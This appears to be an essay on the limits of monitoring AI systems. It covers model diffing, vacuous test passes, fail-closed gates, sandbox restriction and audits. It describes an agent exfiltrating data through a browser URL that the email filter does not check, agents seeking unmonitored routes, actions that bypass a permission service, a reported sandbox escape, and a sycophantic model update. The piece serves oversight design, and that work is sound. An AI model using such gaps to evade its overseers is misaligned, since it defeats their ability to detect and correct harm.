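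A developer wants the features that belong to only one model, but standard crosscoders favour shared ones. This is probably because a crosscoder can hold only a limited number of features, and a shared feature helps it describe both models. The same work addresses this with a design that dedicates some features to each model. Even so, a change might not appear as a new feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites evidence that further training mostly adjusts mechanisms a model already has.

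The comparison also depends on the older version being sound. If both versions have the same flaw, the comparison will not reveal it, as in the Hubble mirror test. When the comparison does find differences, a developer must still decide which ones matter.

### People who notice something wrong

Users and staff can report a problem without having a category for it. A user can write that the answers "feel worse", for example. People had vague impressions like this before anyone diagnosed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update or Anthropic's routing bug.

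Suppose a service receives about 400 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 20. A new fault affects 5,000 users a day, and one in 200 of them complains, which adds 25 complaints. The new total of 425 is within the normal daily variation. But if all 25 mention Thai characters in English answers, someone who reads them together will recognise the fault at once. A complaint form that offered only the options "wrong", "slow" and "rude" would not record that detail.

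Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can describe near misses and confusing procedures through confidential reporting systems, often with some protection from punishment for honest mistakes. A pilot might report that two route names sound alike over the radio, a hazard that no instrument on the aircraft measures. The number of reports doesn't reliably show how often a hazard occurs, because it also depends on how willing people are to report. AI companies could collect similar reports from staff who work with their agents every day.

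People rarely complain about what they enjoy, so flattery can spread without protest. They also can't report problems they can't see. If a lending model wrongly rejects applicants from one district, each applicant sees only their own rejection, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares many rejections.

### Is a list of failures necessary?

In all these methods, what a monitor can find depends on how it represents the system's behaviour and on whether a reader recognises the problem. The best evidence against this comes from the first part of Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, when they collected the natural behaviours. They took tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT, and had the model under study answer each one 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and flagged anything unexpected. An AI agent then ran 5 to 15 experiments with edited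 prompts to find the cause.

The process produced thousands of explanations, many of them for behaviours that few people would think to check for. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

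This shows that a monitor can find a failure even when nobody has anticipated the failure or the features that would reveal it. Opus received the full text of the answers instead of a few chosen measurements, so it could notice many kinds of oddity. Similarly, Treutlein and colleagues' researcher found many of the clearest examples of sabotage in transcripts with high scores for "bizarre" behaviour, a category vague enough to include things nobody had specified.

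Cheaper reading can let a monitor examine more text, but some failures, such as an outdated price from a database, leave no trace even in the full text. A monitor that shares the model's misconceptions would not find the resulting mistakes unexpected. Karvonen and colleagues report thousands of discoveries, but they had no independent count of the unexpected behaviours in their sample, so we can't tell what share Opus missed.

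## What does a monitor's silence show, and what if coverage cannot be widened?

Suppose 5% of systems have failed. Half of the failures change variables that a monitor observes, and each reading detects 90% of these failures. The other half change nothing the monitor observes. There are no false alarms.

Out of 10,000 such systems, 500 have failed, 250 of them in observed variables. One reading catches 225 of those 250. That leaves 25 + 250 = 275 failures among the 9,775 systems without an alarm, so a clean reading lowers the probability of failure from 5% to 2.8%. Ten readings catch practically all of the failures in observed variables, but the other 250 remain, so further readings can't lower the probability below about 2.6% (250 out of 9,750).

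Even this small gain assumes that each reading has an independent chance of catching the failure. If the first reading missed 25 failures because of a badly placed threshold, the next nine may miss them too, which would leave the probability at 2.8%.

Suppose the operator also runs a single check on a variable that the monitor doesn't observe, and this check catches only half of the hidden failures. Among the 9,625 systems that pass both the ten monitor readings and the new check, 125 failures remain, or 1.3%. The new check halves the risk, whereas an eleventh monitor reading would barely change it. As with joint miss rates, the gain depends on whether the new check catches failures that the monitor misses.

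The result also depends heavily on the assumption that half of the failures are observable:

| Share of failures in observed variables | Probability of failure after 1 clean reading | After 10 clean readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A long run of clean readings barely helps an operator work out which row applies, since it is likely in every row.

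The calculation also assumes that the monitor is working. If there is a 10% chance that it has stopped examining anything, ten clean readings lower the probability of failure only to 2.8%, as far as one clean reading would if the monitor were certain to be working.

### Passes that examined nothing

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) points out that a clean report means something only if someone has separately established that the monitor can raise an alarm. In *Silent Success*, Jeon (2026) describes a vacuous pass that lasted about two weeks in an automatic gate. The gate decided whether new versions of a system that detects conditions in sensor data could go ahead. On the recorded run, it passed in 48 seconds after running neither of the two false-alarm checks and only six of the eight consistency checks.

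One of the databases had not been set up, so every check that needed it stopped with an error, and the software marked those checks "unavailable". The gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, and passed if there were none. No check had produced a result, so the gate passed. A second rule blocked the release only if the combined result was "false", so "no answer" also passed. The only outward sign of trouble was the short running time, which can be mistaken for good performance.

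Jeon repaired the gate by making it fail whenever fewer checks ran than were defined. The next build failed because only six of the eight checks ran, the same result that the gate had previously passed. The repair covers only whether the checks run. Separate work later found a detector that was triggering by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, and the repaired gate would have passed even if that detector had stopped triggering.

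Jeon then collected eight further cases:

| What someone relied on | What was actually true |
|---|---|
| a comment about how a database marks demonstration data | the comment described a different database |
| a search for every value of a certain field | two values were written in a form the search didn't match |
| a declared table layout with 3 columns | the live table had 8 |
| backup files with the right size and checksum | nobody could load them |
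| the order of four rows in a report | the rows were tied, so the order was arbitrary |
| a setting for how long to keep stored data | the setting never reached the code that stored the data |
| the removal of a sensitive word list from a code repository | an earlier version, already uploaded, still contained it |
| a counter of free slots in a cache | it reached 15,692, although the cache holds 8,192 |

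In each of these, as with the gate, a person or program treated a description of a system as evidence of its state, though most aren't vacuous passes in the strict sense. Jeon reports that a single query, command or comparison would have exposed seven of the nine.

The collection can't show how common such errors are. Six of the nine cases come from one project, one from Jeon's own work on the paper, and two from open-source software. Jeon noticed the last two while looking for this pattern and kept no count of systems that turned out to be fine. Knowing the pattern didn't prevent it. Jeon lists eleven instances from the period of the study. In one, a safety check on new code never ran because nobody had applied the setting that switches it on.

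*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) does supply a denominator, though only for one kind of rule. Of 113 rules for refusing requests, 12 matched no request. These 12 passed a test that no rule refuses a legitimate request, because they refused nothing. One applied to "registered private receivers" of documents, but all 16 private receivers in the dataset were unregistered. The remedy was to require every rule to match at least one request, which took no extra work to check.

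Mathematical proofs can also pass vacuously, because contradictory assumptions imply any conclusion. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that replaces the conclusion of a machine-checked proof with an arbitrary placeholder. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, and the software changes its status from "verified" back to "unverified".

### Exposing an idle monitor

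Jeon's main remedy is a third verdict, "unable to determine", alongside "pass" and "violation". *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) also calls for one and points out that counting unexamined cases as passes or violations distorts the statistics. Suppose a monitor evaluates 900 of an agent's 1,000 actions and finds 9 violations. Counting the other 100 as passes gives a violation rate of 0.9%, and counting them as violations gives 10.9%. The evidence supports only a rate of 1% among the evaluated actions.

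A missing result can have several causes, which may call for different responses. If a check can't read a file, an AI agent may have produced a bad file, or the checking software may be broken. One of Xu and Tao's checks could not run on one version of their software because that version lacked the functions the check needed. Bhardwaj and colleagues settle such cases by who was responsible for the file. A missing or unreadable file counts as failed work if the agent was responsible for it, and as a system fault if the surrounding system was. The designer records who is responsible for which files before the run, so nobody has to guess afterwards.

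An operator can also plant a known fault at regular intervals and confirm that it sets off an alarm. Doing this daily would have prevented Jeon's gate from staying idle for two weeks, provided that the planted fault needed the database that wasn't set up. A fault planted in a different database would have triggered the alarm and given false reassurance. Spraying artificial smoke at a smoke alarm tests more than pressing its button, because the smoke has to reach the sensor, but neither test makes the alarm respond to carbon monoxide. In the opening example, a successful self-test removes doubt about whether the monitor works, which brings the probability of failure back down to 2.6% but no lower.

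Someone has to decide in advance what happens when a check returns "unable to determine". In that case, Jeon's repaired gate blocks the release when it runs in the automatic build system, but not when developers test offline on their own machines. Xu and Tao suggest that if a violation would be irreversible, being unable to check for it should count as a failure.

None of these remedies reveals a structurally invisible failure. There are three broad positions on how an operator who can't add a measurement should run the system.

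### Restricting what the system can do

A greenhouse with a permanent opening instead of a vent can't have a stuck vent, so its monitor doesn't need a vent sensor. Removing possible states also reduces the variety that a regulator must match under Ashby's law.

McCann (2026) applies this idea to AI agents in *The Two Boundaries* and argues that monitoring can't govern actions it doesn't observe. In one of his examples, an agent can query a database, send emails and browse the web, while a filter checks its emails for sensitive data. The agent could put the data into a web address and send it out through the browser, which the filter doesn't check. Adding a filter for the browser would still leave the next unexpected route open.

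He also argues that the chance of an action falling in a small gap grows with use. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1% chance of falling in the gap, the chance of at least one uncovered action is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, after 100 actions. After 1,000 actions it is 99.996%.

But an uncovered action isn't necessarily harmful. With McCann's 1% gap, if 1 action in 10,000 is harmful regardless of the route it takes, the chance of an uncovered harmful action among 1,000 actions is about 0.1%. That chance could be far higher if an agent looks for unmonitored routes and uses them for the actions a monitor would flag.

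McCann instead proposes separating computing from acting. The agent's code can calculate anything, but it can affect the world only by submitting a structured request, such as "send this email to this address". A single gateway checks whether the agent has permission and carries out or refuses the request. McCann draws support from Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Checking whether the agent has permission for a request is a much simpler problem that an algorithm can always solve.

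The gateway solves this problem by checking whether an action is permitted, which is easier than checking whether it is correct. It can guarantee that an agent without permission to issue refunds never issues one, but not that an agent with permission refunds the right customer. McCann acknowledges that a gateway enforces a bad policy just as strictly as a good one.

Another reply is that restrictions, like monitors, depend on a list of known pathways. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) offers formal guarantees about what an agent can do, but they hold only if the agent has no other effect on the world through files, network connections, shared memory or messages. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) attaches the same condition to sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a sandbox, and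 *SideKernel* (2026) cites their escape as a sign of how hard it is to contain powerful agents.

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, tested what happens when the list is incomplete. Agents in his design only propose actions, and a central service checks each proposal against the current rules before carrying it out. When every action went through the service, 18 approved commands produced 18 effects. Salas then added eight actions that bypassed the service by using their own passwords or keys. The service's records remained fully consistent but contained none of the eight. A separate journal, kept by the system on which the actions took effect, revealed all eight within about 0.13 seconds, after they had already happened. Everything ran on one computer, and the journal was complete by design, which an operator can't assume elsewhere.

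Some evidence suggests that developers haven't closed this gap. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI company that had not evaluated its sandboxing against its own list of risk pathways. The company also recognises that models may discover unmonitored channels.

Even so, restriction has two advantages over monitoring. It requires a list of the channels through which a system can act, which is often much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong within them. A designer can also start with no permissions and grant them one at a time, so a forgotten channel usually stays closed. The exceptions are channels that are open without anyone having granted them, such as a flaw in the sandbox.

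Restriction is therefore most useful when a system needs only a few channels and misuse of any other would be serious, as with an agent that prepares payments. It helps least when the system needs broad access to be useful, or when the likely failures are permitted actions done badly. It is also hard to add later. McCann says most existing agent systems would need rebuilding because their code mixes calculation with action. He measured no noticeable delay from the checks on his own system (0.23 milliseconds per action with them, 0.24 without), but he tested only 50 runs on one machine, and he works for Mashin, the company behind the research.

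### Blocking what cannot be checked

A system that "fails closed" refuses an action when the check on it breaks down, while one that "fails open" lets the action proceed. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls failing closed the only acceptable default where regulations require guarantees. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds that if a layer fails open, its guarantees hold only when nothing is wrong, which is when they are least needed.

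The timing of the refusal matters. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* distinguishes blocking an action from letting it run and withholding the result. If an agent has already deleted a database, hiding the confirmation message does not restore it.

The obvious drawback is lost service. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* concedes that an outage in the checking layer stops every agent that depends on it, so the layer must be as reliable as the most critical of those agents. Each action also has to wait for a network request, a decision and a permanent record. Salas accepts such pauses because companies already know how to plan for outages, whereas agents that keep running under outdated rules can do damage without anyone noticing.

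In some settings, stopping is itself dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot control system that fails closed, halting all actions if its safety layer crashes, and warns that this could cause failures in time-critical work. Failing closed also does little about ordinary misses, because the safety layer is still running normally and no halt is triggered. In tests, the system's monitors missed 38.7% of violations, and they detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person was too close.

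Whether to block an action can depend on how much a hidden failure would cost. Suppose an action is worth $10 and has a 2.6% chance of a hidden failure, as in the opening example. If a failure would cost $100, the expected loss is $2.60, and it makes sense to proceed. If it would cost $1,000, the expected loss is $26, and it makes sense to block the action until someone can check it.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind. Its system estimates an upper limit on the risk it can't observe directly, and allows an action only if the agent's estimated ability to act correctly exceeds that limit by a safety margin. The limit is the sum of terms for drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and harm that appears only across a sequence of actions. For instance, one transfer of $4,800 may be normal, but five in a row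 to the same account may be an attempt to avoid a reporting threshold.

The system has to estimate all three terms from data it observes, so the terms cover hidden risks only if those risks leave a statistical trace in that data. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that other failures, such as some forms of AI deception, might need additional terms. They have not yet tested the method empirically.

Blocking by default is similarly limited to gaps that someone has thought to list. A greenhouse gate that has "vent works" on its list but no vent sensor can return "unable to determine" and refuse to proceed, but it passes if nobody listed the vent. The case for blocking by default is therefore strongest when the gap is known, a wrong action would be irreversible, and waiting is safe.

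### Limiting the damage

An operator can also accept that some failures will go undetected and try to keep them small. Suppose a fault harms 1 user in 100. Releasing it to a million users at once harms 10,000 people, while releasing it to 1% of them first harms 100. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, adopted a plan called "Fail Small" after two major outages within six weeks. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026) reports that the plan included controlled rollouts to make a bad change less likely to bring down the whole network. In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the work was complete and, in the company's own assessment, had made configuration changes safer.

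A gradual release helps only if something reveals the fault before the next stage. OpenAI gave its sycophantic GPT-4o update to a small group of users first, and they liked it. A fault whose effects take months to appear can pass through every stage of a week-long release.

A failure that someone discovers late does less damage if its effects can be reversed. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody can recall confidential data once an agent has sent it to an outsider. Salas notes that the current rules might also prohibit a corrective action. An operator can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying its effect, for example by moving deleted files to a folder for 30 days before erasing them.

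Random audits can find failures that a monitor misses, if the auditors use evidence that the monitor doesn't receive. Suppose they investigate 1% of cases in depth and recognise any failure they examine. A hidden fault that affects 100 cases then has a 63% chance of being found, by the same arithmetic that McCann uses to show how a 1% gap grows. At 300 cases the chance is 95%, in line with the rule of three. But a fault that occurs only once has a 1% chance of being found, and if it does all its damage immediately, the audit would find it too late to prevent that damage.

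The cases selected for audit have to include some that looked normal. If auditors examine only those the monitor flags, they will never look at a failure in its blind set. Auditing silent cases at random also gives an estimate of how often they contain failures, which the clean readings alone can't provide.

Auditors also need records that contain the relevant facts. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, imagines one AI agent that may read confidential documents about a business deal and another that may send messages to a trading desk. A tamper-proof log can show that both agents stayed within their permissions, but not whether confidential information reached the traders, unless it also records which documents were confidential and which messages drew on them. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts can reach correct findings without such records,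 but has not reported results. If they can't, an operator has to choose what to record before knowing what the auditors will need.

Accepting the gap is most defensible when individual failures are small, repeated and reversible. When they aren't, an operator can also restrict what the system is allowed to do. Suppose the shop's AI agent, which issues 50 refunds a day averaging $20 each, starts sending 10% of them to the wrong customers. Someone who checks one random refund a day against the original payment will take 10 days on average to find a wrong one, and by then the shop will have misdirected about 50 refunds, worth $1,000. If the payment system also refuses any refund above $50, those 50 errors can't cost more than $2,500, even if the agent starts getting the amounts wrong as well.
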